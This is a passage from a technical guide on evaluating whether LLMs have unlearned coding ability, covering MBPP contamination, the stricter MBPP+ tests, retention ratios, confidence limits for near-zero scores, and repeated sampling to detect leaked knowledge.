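In *MHPP*, Dai, Lu and colleagues (2024) ran the test problems through an existing leakage-detection tool and also found many of them by hand on sites such as GeeksforGeeks, which publishes programming tutorials.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest search, reported in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They looked for semantic duplicates, meaning training examples that restate a benchmark problem, pose a more general version of it, or supply the idea needed to solve it. They searched all the post-training data of Olmo 3, a model with public training data, and a 1 percent sample of its pretraining data. An embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts lie close together, found the 100 nearest examples to each problem in each of five datasets. A language model then classified these examples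 as duplicates or not, and a second model checked the positive cases.

| Source | Data searched | Criterion | MBPP problems affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin and colleagues | Their own pretraining data | More than half of the solution's lines | 3.3% of 974 |
| *CodeRL* | APPS training data | More than half of the solution's lines | 12.6% of 974 |
| Riddell and colleagues | The Pile | Perfect match in characters or structure | 3.6% of 500 |
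| Riddell and colleagues | StarCoderData | Perfect match in characters or structure | 20.8% of 500 |
| Dai and colleagues | Sources covered by the tool | Flag from the leakage detector | 65.4% of the test set |
| Spiesberger and colleagues | Olmo 3 data | Semantic duplicate | 100% |

The 100 percent figure may include false matches. When Spiesberger and colleagues checked the first judge by hand, they found that it wrongly accepted up to 5.5 percent of the pairs that were not duplicates. With 100 candidates per dataset, even a small error rate could give almost every problem a false match. The second check reduces this risk. The same procedure also found duplicates for only 76 percent of problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site, so errors alone are unlikely to explain the result. A simpler explanation is that MBPP problems involve common tasks. For example, one of the duplicates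 they print is a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of Python code is likely to contain several of these.

For unlearning, it matters more how much of a score depends on this exposure. Riddell and colleagues found that StarCoderBase-15.5B solved 71.2 percent of the 104 test problems with a perfect match in its training data, StarCoderData, and 33.8 percent of the other 396, for an overall score of 41.6 percent. If an unlearning method removed only the advantage on the matched problems, the score would fall by nearly 8 points while the general skill stayed the same. The true advantage may be larger, because the matched problems seem to be harder than average. CodeGen-NL-16B, which was trained on the Pile instead, solved 11.5 percent of them and 21.7 percent of the rest.

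Losing memorised answers could therefore explain a moderate fall in pass@1 for a model like this one, but not a fall to zero, because the model also solved about a third of the problems without a perfect match.

Semantic duplicates are harder to interpret, because a model that has practised similar tasks may have learned to program from them. Spiesberger and colleagues tested this by training Olmo 3 on half of the problems and testing it on both halves:

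| Training material | Half used in training | Other half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

Exact copies helped mainly with the copied problems. Semantic duplicates helped about equally with both halves of MBPP and also raised the score on HumanEval. Each score has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the gain on the other half of MBPP could be chance, but the pattern suggests that semantic duplicates teach some general skill. If so, a model that lost what it had learned from them would lose part of its coding ability, which is what coding unlearning aims to do, so exact copies are a greater threat to an evaluation than semantic duplicates.

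A developer's statement that it has cleaned its training data is weak reassurance. Spiesberger and colleagues applied a range of standard filters to the MBPP duplicates they had found, and together the filters removed 0.57 percent of them. In *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024) add that contamination can come from synthetic exercises that developers generate with other models, and from choosing between versions of a model by their benchmark scores. When they added one popular synthetic set to a model's training data, the model's MBPP score rose by 2 percent and its HumanEval score by 9 percent, but its score on newly written problems did not change.

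Meta and Mistral have not published the training data of the models in the two main unlearning experiments, so outsiders cannot tell which of the 378 problems it contains. As a substitute, an evaluator can use the matches released by Riddell and colleagues to report the problems with known public copies separately. If pass@1 falls to zero in both groups, losing memorized copies is not the main cause of the drop.

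### What to report

The prompt can change the result even when the problems are the same. For Austin and colleagues' largest model, 10.2 percent of samples passed when the prompt had no worked examples and 16.8 percent when it had three. The choice of examples also made a large difference, but showing one test instead of three made very little. EvalPlus uses different prompts for base and chat models, and with some backends it chooses between them by checking whether the model's files include a chat template. If an unlearned model is saved without that template, EvalPlus could give it a different prompt from the original model's.

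Code extraction needs the same attention, because the EvalPlus tool that strips away any English around the code has changed between releases. An evaluator should keep the raw answers so that others can repeat the extraction. EvalPlus also counts an answer that runs out of time as a failure.

*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) shows how little space good reporting takes. In a few sentences it identifies the full version of MBPP, gives the sizes of the training and test splits, explains that the prompt contains the description and the first test, and confirms that the validation problems played no part in the reported score. A report on unlearning could follow this pattern:

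| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Version | MBPP+ v0.2.1, 378 problems, run with EvalPlus 0.3.1 |
| Task IDs | Full list published, with separate scores for 601–974 and for the rest |
| Prompt | Full text published: description and first test, no worked examples, same chat format before and after unlearning |
| Decoding | Greedy, one answer per problem, at most 1,024 new tokens |
| Code extraction | EvalPlus's own tool and default time limits, with raw answers published |

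## Choose the test suite: how the extra tests of MBPP+ change a forgetting score

After fixing the set of problems, an evaluator still has to choose the tests. The same answers to the same 378 problems can get widely different scores on MBPP and MBPP+. Before unlearning, the Llama model that Xie and colleagues used wrote 262 programs that passed the three base tests for each problem. Of these, 214 also passed the extended tests. The other 48 count as successes on MBPP but failures on MBPP+.

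### How EvalPlus builds the extended tests

Liu and colleagues designed their method for HumanEval and named MBPP as a future target. The EvalPlus team later released MBPP+. The method starts from a reference solution, which the researchers assume is correct, and generates many new inputs for it.

ChatGPT writes the first inputs from a prompt that contains the reference solution, a few existing test inputs and a request for inputs that would expose mistakes. Three such prompts per HumanEval problem produced about 30 seed inputs. Liu and colleagues used a language model for this step because some functions accept only inputs with a particular structure, such as palindromes, which simpler generators rarely produce.

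Generating thousands of inputs with a large model would be slow and expensive, so a simple program makes more inputs from the seeds by type-aware mutation. It picks an input at random and makes a small change that suits the data type, such as changing a number by 1 or removing, repeating or altering part of a string or list. The program adds the result to the pool and may later pick it and change it again. Liu and colleagues aimed for 1,000 further inputs per HumanEval problem.

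Some of these inputs would be unfair, because two correct versions of a function meant for positive numbers may treat −1 differently. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote input rules by hand, such as `assert n > 0`, for 83 of the 164 HumanEval problems and discarded any input that broke them.

The last step is to run the reference solution on each input and record its output as the expected answer. The first base test for task 2, the shared-elements problem, uses the lists 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10. Mutation could change the 6 to a 7, and the reference solution would then return 4, 5 and 7. A model's program passes the new test if it returns the same elements.

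Nobody has to work out the answers by hand, so adding tests takes little effort. EvalPlus gives MBPP+ 35 times as many tests as MBPP, or about a hundred per problem. But a mistake in the reference solution becomes a mistake in the tests. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 original reference solutions, including a date checker that rejected 31 December 1999. They rewrote all the reference solutions for HumanEval+, their extended version of the benchmark.

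Many of the tests in MBPP+ catch the same errors, so having 35 times as many tests does not make it 35 times as strict. Liu and colleagues showed this for HumanEval+ by cutting it from an average of 764 tests per problem to 16. The tests they kept still exercised the same parts of the reference code, exposed the same planted bugs and failed the same wrong programs from other models. StarCoder scored 29.3 percent on both suites, and ChatGPT scored 63.4 percent on the full suite and 65.2 percent on the reduced one.

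### A program that passes three tests and fails a fourth

Task 7 in MBPP asks for a function that finds all words of at least four characters in a string. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan print this answer from GPT-3.5:

```
def find_char_long(string):
    words = string.split()
    return [word for word in words if len(word) >= 4]
```

The function splits the string at spaces and keeps the pieces that are long enough. The three base tests use the strings "Please move back to stream", "Jing Eco and Tech" and "Jhingai wulu road Zone 3". None contains punctuation, and the function returns the right words for all three.

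One of the extended tests uses a sentence that ends with "characters long." The function leaves the full stop attached to the last word, so its answer includes "long." as well as the "long" from earlier in the sentence. The expected answer has only "long", so the function fails the test and the problem counts as unsolved on MBPP+.

The task description does not mention punctuation, so this is arguably a misunderstanding as much as a bug. Another GPT-3.5 program in the same paper has a similar fault. It is meant to return the difference between the first even and the first odd number in a list (Task 594). It finds both numbers but returns the absolute difference, so it fails whenever the answer should be negative. A model that writes either of these programs can clearly code, yet it receives no credit for them on MBPP+.

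Other programs pass the base tests with a worse method. Task 238 asks for the number of non-empty substrings in a string. For each position in the string, a program from one of Cohere's Command models multiplies the number of letters from there to the end by how often the current letter occurs in the whole string, then adds up the results. If no letter repeats, the multiplier is always 1 and the total is right. For "abc" it is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. For "aab" it is 6 + 4 + 1 = 11, but the correct answer is still 6. The program passed the base tests by luck, though the model could still write valid Python with two working loops.

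Stroebl and colleagues call any program that passes the base tests but fails the extended ones a false positive. The errors in these programs range from small oversights to wrong algorithms, and a pass@1 score does not distinguish between them.

### Why a stricter suite favours a claim of forgetting

To count towards the MBPP+ score, which EvalPlus labels "Base + Extra", a program must pass the base tests as well as the extended ones. Adding tests can turn a pass into a failure but never a failure into a pass, so for the same answers to the same problems,

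MBPP+ score ≤ MBPP score

In the extreme case where every problem included an impossible test, every model would score zero, including models that had not undergone unlearning. An unlearning method evaluated only on that suite would appear to have removed coding ability completely.

Strict tests are the cautious choice for showing that a model codes well, because unfair or unusually demanding tests can lower its score. NVIDIA's *Evaluate EvalPlus*, a tutorial for the company's testing software, accordingly advises users to treat the result on the extended tests as the stricter headline figure. When the claim is that a model has forgotten how to code, a lower score supports the claim, so the base suite is the cautious choice.

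Technical faults that turn passes into failures have the same effect. By default, EvalPlus gives a program one second per test, or four times the reference solution's running time if that is longer, and it warns users not to overload the machine during an evaluation. A suite with more tests gives a correct program more chances to time out. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, found a similar fault in an earlier study's software, which counted process start-up time towards the limit. On a busy machine, many correct programs failed their own tests. In an unlearning experiment, such failures would look like forgetting. Running the original and unlearned models on the same machine, under the same load, makes this error easier to notice.

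Time limits also differ between tools. EvalScope, another evaluation package, allows 20 seconds per problem by default, so a slow program could pass there and fail under EvalPlus. The evaluator should use one tool throughout and check that it counts a program as passing MBPP+ only if the program also passes the base tests. If a tool uses the extra tests alone, the MBPP+ score can exceed the MBPP score.

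A good argument for using the extended tests anyway is that they remove lucky passes. These are a particular concern with MBPP because the prompt often includes the base tests, as EvalScope's does. A model could therefore write a function that returns the listed answers for the listed inputs without solving the problem. Such a function would almost certainly fail on inputs outside the prompt. Stroebl and colleagues also found that, on HumanEval, false positives followed instructions about naming and layout less often than correct programs did, which suggests that false positives tend to be worse code in general.

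This argument holds for passes, because an unlearned model's pass on the extended tests is better evidence of surviving ability than a pass on the base tests alone. But a claim of forgetting depends on failures, and failing a stricter suite is weaker evidence that the model can't program, because competent programs fail it more often.

### The Reveal and Release scores on both suites

The score that remains after unlearning depends on how strict the tests were from the start. The retention ratio corrects for this, as long as both scores come from the same suite. The table gives both ratios for Xie and colleagues' Llama experiment, with the scores converted to numbers of problems out of 378:

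| Method | Passed base tests | Passed all tests | Retention on MBPP | Retention on MBPP+ | Base passes that failed extended tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 262 | 214 | – | – | 48 (18%) |
| DPO | 264 | 221 | 100.8% | 103.3% | 43 (16%) |
| RMU | 78 | 60 | 29.8% | 28.0% | 18 (23%) |
| Ext-Sub | 25 | 19 | 9.5% | 8.9% | 6 (24%) |
| PEM-external | 7 | 5 | 2.7% | 2.3% | 2 (29%) |
| Reveal and Release | 1 | 0 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1 of 1 |

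Whether RMU's forgetting looks deeper or shallower on MBPP+ than on MBPP depends on the measure. Its remaining score is lower on MBPP+ (0.159 against 0.206), which makes the forgetting look deeper, but its score also fell by fewer points (40.7 against 48.7), which makes it look shallower. Both differences arise mainly because the original model started lower on MBPP+. RMU left about the same fraction of the original performance on both suites, with retention ratios of 28.0 percent on MBPP+ and 29.8 percent on MBPP.

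The small gap that remains between the two ratios has a simple source. Let q be the share of base passes that also pass the extended tests. Then

retention on MBPP+ = retention on MBPP × (q after unlearning / q before unlearning)

For RMU, q, the share of solutions passing the base tests that also pass the extra tests, was 214/262, or 0.817, before unlearning and 60/78, or 0.769, afterwards. Multiplying the MBPP ratio of 0.298 by 0.769/0.817 gives the MBPP+ ratio of 0.280. The two ratios differ only if unlearning changes q.

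The MBPP+ retention ratio can exceed the MBPP ratio, even though the MBPP+ score can't exceed the MBPP score. This happens for DPO in the table and in Li, Sun and Weng's experiment with Llama-3-70B and Key Space Detection. In that experiment, the number of problems the model solved fell from 231 to 2 on the base tests and from 193 to 2 on all the tests, so retention was 0.9 percent on MBPP and 1.0 percent on MBPP+.

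In Xie and colleagues' results, the five methods rank in the same order on MBPP and MBPP+ for both Llama and Mistral, so the choice of suite does not affect which method appears to forget most. Mistral's retention was 78.9 percent on MBPP and 74.7 percent on MBPP+ for RMU, 5.0 and 4.7 percent for Ext-Sub, and 1.0 and 0.6 percent for PEM-external.

Stricter tests can change a ranking when models score close together. Liu and colleagues found that ChatGPT led Phind-CodeLlama on HumanEval, 73.2 percent to 71.3 percent, but trailed it on HumanEval+, 63.4 percent to 67.1 percent. The scores of Xie and colleagues' methods are mostly much further apart, at least in relative terms, so a reordering was less likely.

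Xie and colleagues cite the score of zero on MBPP+ to demonstrate near-complete removal. The score of 0.003 on MBPP supports almost the same reading, since it differs by a single program. Their result therefore does not depend on the stricter suite, and quoting the MBPP score would have been more cautious.

Here, the choice of baseline matters about as much as the choice of tests. In a separate table that follows the coding experiment step by step, Xie and colleagues give the original Llama model 0.659 on MBPP and 0.553 on MBPP+, instead of the 0.693 and 0.566 in the main table. They do not explain the difference, and the GSM8K score is the same in both tables. With the lower baselines, RMU's retention becomes 31.3 percent on MBPP and 28.7 percent on MBPP+. The MBPP figure changes by 1.5 points, nearly as much as the 1.7-point gap between the suites in the main table.

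### Whether the surviving programs are luckier

EvalPlus suggests comparing the base score with the extended score, because a large drop means that a model's code tends to be fragile. For an unlearned model, the drop in points is misleading. It fell from 12.7 points for the original Llama model to 0.3 points after Reveal and Release only because almost no passes were left to lose. The share of base passes that fail the extended tests is a better measure.

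Among the methods that reduced coding on Llama, that share appears to rise as the score falls, from 18 percent before unlearning to 23, 24 and 29 percent. If the rise were real, unlearning would have made the model's remaining programs less reliable as well as fewer.

Stroebl and colleagues found a similar pattern among ordinary models. They collected at least 50 programs per model for each MBPP+ problem, then ran those that passed the base tests against the extended tests. Weaker models produced false positives more often, and the relationship was nearly linear across several model families. Most of the effect came from problems with poor base tests. On 128 of the 321 MBPP problems they analysed, fewer than 90 percent of the programs that passed the base tests were correct.

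The unlearning counts are too small to establish the same trend. At the original model's rate of 18 percent, we would expect about 14 false positives among RMU's 78 base passes, 5 among Ext-Sub's 25 and 1 among PEM-external's 7. The actual numbers are 18, 6 and 2, and chance could easily produce differences of that size.

Xie and colleagues' intermediate results don't show a steady rise in the share of false positives either. After the first subtraction, the Llama model passed the base tests on 20 problems but failed the extended tests on 3 of them, or 15 percent. After the mathematics module was added, it passed the base tests on 40 problems but failed the extended tests on 8 of them, or 20 percent. The share was therefore lower after the first subtraction, when the model was weaker.

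The two calculations also weight problems differently. Stroebl and colleagues estimate the chance that a passing program is correct on each problem and then average over problems, so a hard problem counts as much as an easy one. The shares in the table pool all the passes. Pooling can hide the effect because a weak model mostly passes easy problems, where a program that passes the base tests is more likely to be correct. Liu and colleagues' HumanEval results, which allow the pooled calculation for many models, show no clear trend. GPT-4 lost 14 percent of its base passes on the extended tests, CodeLlama-34B lost 18 percent, the much weaker Vicuna-7B lost 5 percent, and StableLM, which had very few passes, lost none.

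A fair test of whether unlearning makes code more fragile would compare the same problems before and after unlearning, with many samples per problem. Otherwise, a change in the share may only reflect which problems the model can still solve.

### Faulty extended tests

Some failures on MBPP+ are caused by errors in the tests. Stroebl and colleagues found that on 28 of the 378 problems, every program that passed the base tests failed the extended ones, regardless of which model wrote it. The main cause was that the function comparing a program's output with the expected answer crashed on very large numbers. They removed these problems, leaving 350.

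The paper then excludes another 29 problems because some programs passed the extended tests but failed the base tests, leaving 321. It describes the 350 as its final evaluation set but uses the 321 when counting problems with poor base tests. Removing the 29 did not change the results much.

The 28 problems could seriously mislead someone who looks only at MBPP+. An unlearned model that could still write correct programs for all 28, but for no other problems, would score 28 out of 378, or 7.4 percent, on MBPP and zero on MBPP+. This did not happen in Xie and colleagues' experiment, where the Llama model passed the base tests on only one problem.

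The same faults may explain many of the original model's false positives. Xie and colleagues do not say which release of MBPP+ they used. If it still had all 28 faults, and the model passed the base tests on every affected problem, the faults would account for 28 of the model's 48 false positives. Among the other problems whose base tests the model passed, 20 out of 234 would then be false positives, or 9 percent instead of 18.

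This fault affects retention on MBPP+ less. A problem that no program can pass adds nothing to the score before or after unlearning, so it doesn't change the ratio of the two. It still distorts comparisons between the suites, because the same problem counts on the base tests.

Farrag guarded against such faults when using MBPP+ to check the labels on a collection of correct and buggy programs. He accepted an MBPP+ record only if its function took the expected number of inputs and its reference solution passed the original base tests. Even so, one defective program passed because the MBPP+ reference solution had the same defect.

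Farrag also found a fault with the opposite effect. In the earlier study's published code, the MBPP assertions were inside a function that nothing called, so they never ran. An evaluator can detect both kinds of fault by running the reference solutions, which should pass, and a set of deliberately useless functions, which should fail, through the same software. This check won't find errors in the reference solutions themselves.

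### Report both suites

A published evaluation should give the base and MBPP+ scores before and after unlearning, and the retention ratio on each suite. The original model would also score lower on MBPP+, so a lower score there is not evidence of deeper forgetting. If the two ratios are close, as they are for most of Xie and colleagues' methods, the strictness of the tests has little effect on the result, and the base score should be the main one reported.

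If retention is much lower on MBPP+, the evaluator should read the programs that pass only the base tests. This takes little time when scores are near zero. Across Ext-Sub, PEM-external, and Reveal and Release, 33 of Llama's programs passed the base tests, and only 9 of those failed the extended tests. NVIDIA's software stores the extracted code with a separate pass or fail result for each suite, which makes the job easier.

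EvalPlus normally stops testing a program at its first failure, but its `--test-details` option runs every test, so the evaluator can see whether a program failed one extended test out of a hundred or nearly all of them. A program that failed only one is probably a working solution with a small oversight, like the one for task 7, and should count as evidence that the model can still code.

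## Read a score near zero: counts, confidence limits and repeated sampling

Scores this close to zero are easier to judge as numbers of solved problems than as decimals. Reveal and Release left the Llama model with 0.003 on MBPP and 0.000 on MBPP+. With 378 problems, this means the model solved one problem on MBPP and none on MBPP+.

The total of 378 is an inference from the rounding of Xie and colleagues' scores, and the same rounding rules out the other likely totals:

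| Possible total | Closest scores to 0.693 | Lowest score above zero |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (full test split) | 0.692 and 0.694 | 0.002 |
| 399 (first MBPP+ release) | 0.692 and 0.694 | 0.003 |
| 257 (checked test split) | 0.693 | 0.004 |
| 378 (current MBPP+) | 0.693 | 0.003 |

Of the candidate problem counts, only 378 can produce both 0.693 and 0.003 as rounded scores. About 38 percent of all three-decimal scores between 0 and 1 would fit a count of 378 by chance, so one match means little, but all 32 coding scores in the paper's tables fit.

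If Xie and colleagues had averaged over ten answers per problem, their score of zero could still include a success, because one success in 3,780 attempts is 0.0003, which rounds to 0.000. Evaluators can avoid this ambiguity by publishing counts, as Shan and colleagues do for MBPP+.

### What a zero rules out

When a model solves a share p of N problems, the usual standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N). The original Llama model solved 262 of 378 problems, so its standard error is 2.4 percentage points. On a much larger set of similar problems, it would probably score between 65 and 74 percent.

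At zero this formula breaks down, because it gives an error of zero, as if 378 failures proved that the model could never succeed. Instead, one can find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result. If the true rate is p, the chance of failing all 378 problems is (1 − p)^378. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/378) = 0.0079

The one-sided 95 percent upper limit is therefore 0.79 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of problems gives almost the same answer. Software that reports a two-sided 95 percent interval will give an upper limit of 0.97 percent.

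Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, proposed this kind of limit, known as the Clopper-Pearson bound, for measuring leaks from unlearned models. They draw many answers to one prompt, so their limit applies to that prompt. With one answer to each of 378 problems, the limit applies to the average over problems. The method also works when a few attempts succeed:

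| Result | Solved out of 378 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal and Release, Llama, MBPP+ | 0 | 0.79% |
| Reveal and Release, Llama, MBPP | 1 | 1.25% |
| Key Space Detection, Llama-3-70B, either suite | 2 | 1.66% |
| PEM-external, Llama, MBPP+ | 5 | 2.76% |

These confidence limits apply to new problems of the same kind, with the same prompt and the same way of choosing tokens. Even then they are approximate, because the MBPP+ problems are not a random sample from a larger collection. They do not apply to longer programs, other programming languages, reworded requests or a model after further training. They are also valid only if the testing software worked.

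The zero is a little less informative about how much skill the model kept. The original Llama model failed 164 of the MBPP+ problems, so the unlearned model's failures on those are weak evidence of forgetting. The unlearned model solved none of the 214 problems the original had solved, which gives an upper limit of 1.4 percent. If we treat those 214 as a sample of what the model could once do, it probably kept less than that share of its ability under these test conditions.

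### Compare the same problems before and after

Xie and colleagues report two MBPP baselines for the original Llama model, 0.693 and 0.659, which correspond to 262 and 249 problems solved, a difference of 13. On MBPP+, the baselines differ by 5 problems (214 and 209).

The gap of 13 problems is only 1.4 standard errors, but the standard error measures chance variation from drawing one set of problems instead of another. Here the model and apparently the problems were the same, so something else must have differed, such as the prompt, the code extraction, the software version or random sampling.

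The discrepancy hardly affects the main finding, because a fall to 1 is striking from either baseline, 249 or 262. It matters more for small differences, such as the slight improvement in coding that Xie and colleagues observe with DPO. That gain was 2 problems on MBPP, where the baselines differ by 13, and 7 on MBPP+, where they differ by 5.

To interpret small changes, an evaluator needs to know which problems changed. Shan and colleagues' method for suppressing memorised code, UNBIND, lowered one model's MBPP+ count from 225 to 219. If the two scores came from separate sets of problems, the standard error of the difference would be 3.6 points, and a loss of 1.6 points would mean nothing. Because both runs used the same problems, the evaluator can count the problems lost, L, and gained, G, and use

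standard error = √(L + G − (L − G)²/N) / N

Two very different outcomes could lie behind the loss of six:

| Problems lost | Problems gained | Net change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | −1.6 points | 0.6 points |
| 36 | 30 | −1.6 points | 2.1 points |

If the model lost six problems and gained none, its ability probably declined by a small but real amount. If losses and gains were equally likely, all six changes would be in the same direction only 3 percent of the time. If the model lost 36 problems and gained 30, chance easily explains the net change, even though many individual results changed. The published totals fit both cases, so an evaluator should publish the result for each problem.

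Pairing also helps to compare two methods near zero. Xie and colleagues write that their method, Reveal and Release, beat all the others "by a significant margin". On MBPP+ with Llama, the closest competitor, PEM-external, solved 5 problems and Reveal and Release solved none. If the two methods were equally good, a 5–0 split in either direction would occur about 6 percent of the time. On MBPP the counts were 7 and 1. The chance of a split at least that uneven is about 3 percent if PEM-external also solved the one problem that Reveal and Release solved, and 7 percent if it didn't. On MBPP+ with Mistral, the counts were 1 and 0. Reveal and Release may well make a model forget more than PEM-external does, but these counts are weak evidence for it.

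The loss in mathematics is much clearer. Xie and colleagues report standard errors for GSM8K, and the Llama model's 9.3-point drop after Reveal and Release is about five times the standard error of the difference, even without pairing the results by problem.

### One attempt and many attempts

A model that scores zero under greedy decoding can still have a substantial chance of solving the problem when sampled. Suppose an unlearned model begins 55 percent of its sampled answers with an apology and 45 percent with `def`, the Python keyword that starts a function. If 60 percent of those functions are correct, sampling would solve the problem on 27 percent of attempts. Greedy decoding always takes the more likely opening, so the model would apologise and score zero.

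The 0.79 percent limit does not rule this out if the tested answers were decoded greedily. Xie and colleagues do not state which decoding method they used for coding.

Chen and colleagues estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where n is the number of answers sampled and c is the number that are correct. Suppose a model writes five answers and one is correct. There are 10 ways to choose two of the five, and 6 of them leave out the correct answer, so the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 6/10, or 40 percent. A simpler formula, which treats the observed success rate of one in five as exact, gives 1 − 0.8², or 36 percent, but it underestimates pass@2 on average.

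Small chances add up quickly over many attempts. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 is

1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63

Very different models can have a pass@1 of 1 percent. One might have a 1 percent chance of solving each problem, which gives a pass@100 of 63 percent. Another might always solve 1 percent of the problems and none of the others, so its pass@100 is also 1 percent. A user who could test 100 answers per problem could get working code for most problems from the first model, but for only 1 percent of them from the second.

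### Repeated sampling of unlearned models

Scholten and colleagues found that ordinary sampling retrieved most or all of the supposedly forgotten information from models unlearned with the leading methods they tested. Cheng, Huang and Wang (2025) likewise argue in *A Fully Probabilistic Perspective on Large Language Model Unlearning* that deterministic evaluation can make unlearning look more effective than it is.

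*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of how leaks grow with the number of attempts. It measures the expected score of the most revealing of k answers. When each answer either leaks or does not, its estimator is the same as the one for pass@k.

One of their tests uses TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A small Llama model learned about all the authors and then had to forget 20 of them. Because the authors are invented, the researchers could also use a reference model that had never learned about those 20. They drew 200 answers to each question at temperature 1.0, and another language model judged whether each answer implied the correct one. These are the estimated chances of at least one leak:

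| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Reference model | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.602 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

NPO, BLUR-NPO and LoUK are existing unlearning methods, and RULE-GradDiff is the researchers' own. LoUK seems nearly successful when the model gives one answer per question, but with 128 answers it leaks on about 60 percent of questions. At that point it also leaks more than BLUR-NPO, so a ranking based on single attempts can change when the model gets many attempts.

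Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. But the reference model reached 0.622 without ever learning about the forgotten authors, so much of the rise must come from guessing or from a lenient judge. NPO leaked more than the reference model at every number of attempts, which suggests that it left real knowledge behind. LoUK never leaked more than the reference model, so its steep rise is not good evidence of hidden knowledge.

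One question in their tests on news articles asked which number would replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. The answer was 669. The reference model, whose training data excluded the article, gave nonsense under greedy decoding but guessed 669 in one of its 64 samples. A correct program is much harder to guess than a bus number, especially if it must pass about a hundred tests, so repeated successes on MBPP+ would be stronger evidence of surviving ability than repeated successes on TOFU.

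A score can also stay low under repeated sampling for reasons other than forgetting. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, a model unlearned with NPO scored 26 percent however many answers the researchers sampled, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. Its free-form answers were gibberish. A coding score that stays at zero over hundreds of attempts could likewise come from a model that no longer writes coherent text, so the evaluator should also sample answers on skills the model was meant to keep.

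The model's answers may also have simply become less varied. Scholten and colleagues proposed a penalty that makes answers about forgotten material more predictable, which reduces the chance of sampling a leak. In Reisizadeh and colleagues' test, NPO with this penalty leaked slightly more than NPO alone, 0.764 against 0.745 over 128 answers. RULE-GradDiff instead searches the model's sampled answers for leaks and trains against them. It scored low, but its training targeted almost the same measure that the researchers used to test it.

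More recent work has adopted repeated sampling as a standard check. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) draws 200 answers per question and reports leaks across 64 answers. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) uses plain sampling as one way to recover forgotten knowledge, and *STaR* (2026) scores a model by its worst leak across several decoding methods.

### The evidence from code

These sampling studies test facts and texts rather than programming. *Scrub It Out!* (2025) does report pass@1, pass@5 and pass@10 on HumanEval, but its method is meant to remove sensitive passages from code models, so high scores mean the models kept their coding ability.

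Shan and colleagues sampled models that had unlearned particular programs. For each of 300 target programs, they used six kinds of prompt and collected five answers to each, one greedy and four sampled. With one combination of model and code collection, the original model reproduced at least 50 consecutive tokens of 201 targets, and the model reproduced that much of none of them after unlearning with UNBIND. This is good evidence that 30 attempts rarely recover the text. It is not evidence about the model's ability to program, which UNBIND is meant to preserve.

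Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, come closest to testing a coding skill. They made three models unlearn 20 classic algorithms, then gave them programming tasks that required those algorithms. Each model had 128 trials per algorithm, and a solution had to pass a test suite within a time limit.

Some success rates were so low that a single trial would probably miss them. Without hints, Qwen3-4B-Instruct recovered the Floyd-Warshall algorithm, which finds the shortest routes between all points in a network, in 1 of 128 trials (0.8 percent). It recovered Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor in 2 of 128. For nine of the 20 algorithms, none of the three models succeeded in any trial. Even when a model fails all 128 trials, though, the upper confidence limit on its chance of success per trial is 2.3 percent.

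Such small counts are unstable. Gemma-4-12B recovered Prim's algorithm, which connects all points of a network with the smallest total edge weight, in 4 of 128 trials without a hint and in none with a general hint. The hint is unlikely to have made the task harder, so the difference is probably due to chance.

A trial in this study also gave the model more chances than an attempt in pass@k, because the model could run its code, receive feedback and try again. The models had kept their general programming ability, so a success might mean that they had worked out the algorithm afresh. The study shows that an unlearned model can occasionally succeed at a coding task it fails nearly every time, but not whether this would happen after an attempt to remove Python coding as a whole. Neither Xie and colleagues nor Li, Sun and Weng report pass@k for their unlearned models, so the question remains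 open for both methods.

### Choose the number of samples and the temperature

A sensible plan is to collect one greedy answer per problem, followed by 200 sampled answers. The gain from more samples is easy to calculate for a problem that the model has a 1 percent chance of solving:

| Samples per problem | Chance of at least one success | Upper limit if all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95% |
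| 20 | 18% | 13.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 3.0% |
| 200 | 87% | 1.5% |
| 300 | 95% | 1.0% |

With 200 samples per problem, an evaluator would probably see at least one correct solution to a problem the model solves in 1 percent of attempts, and can estimate pass@100 reasonably well. Reisizadeh and colleagues also chose 200, and they show that estimating pass@k from more than k samples gives a less variable result than drawing exactly k.

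Sampling 200 answers to each of the 378 problems produces 75,600 programs. If every one failed, the upper limit on the average chance that an attempt succeeds would be about 0.004 percent, or 1 in 25,000. This limit would apply only to those 378 problems. A limit for new problems of the same kind depends more on the number of different problems tested than on the number of attempts at each.

An evaluator with little computing time could start with 20 samples per problem. If each sample has, on average, a 1 percent chance of being correct, this should produce about 76 correct programs, enough to show that some ability remains.

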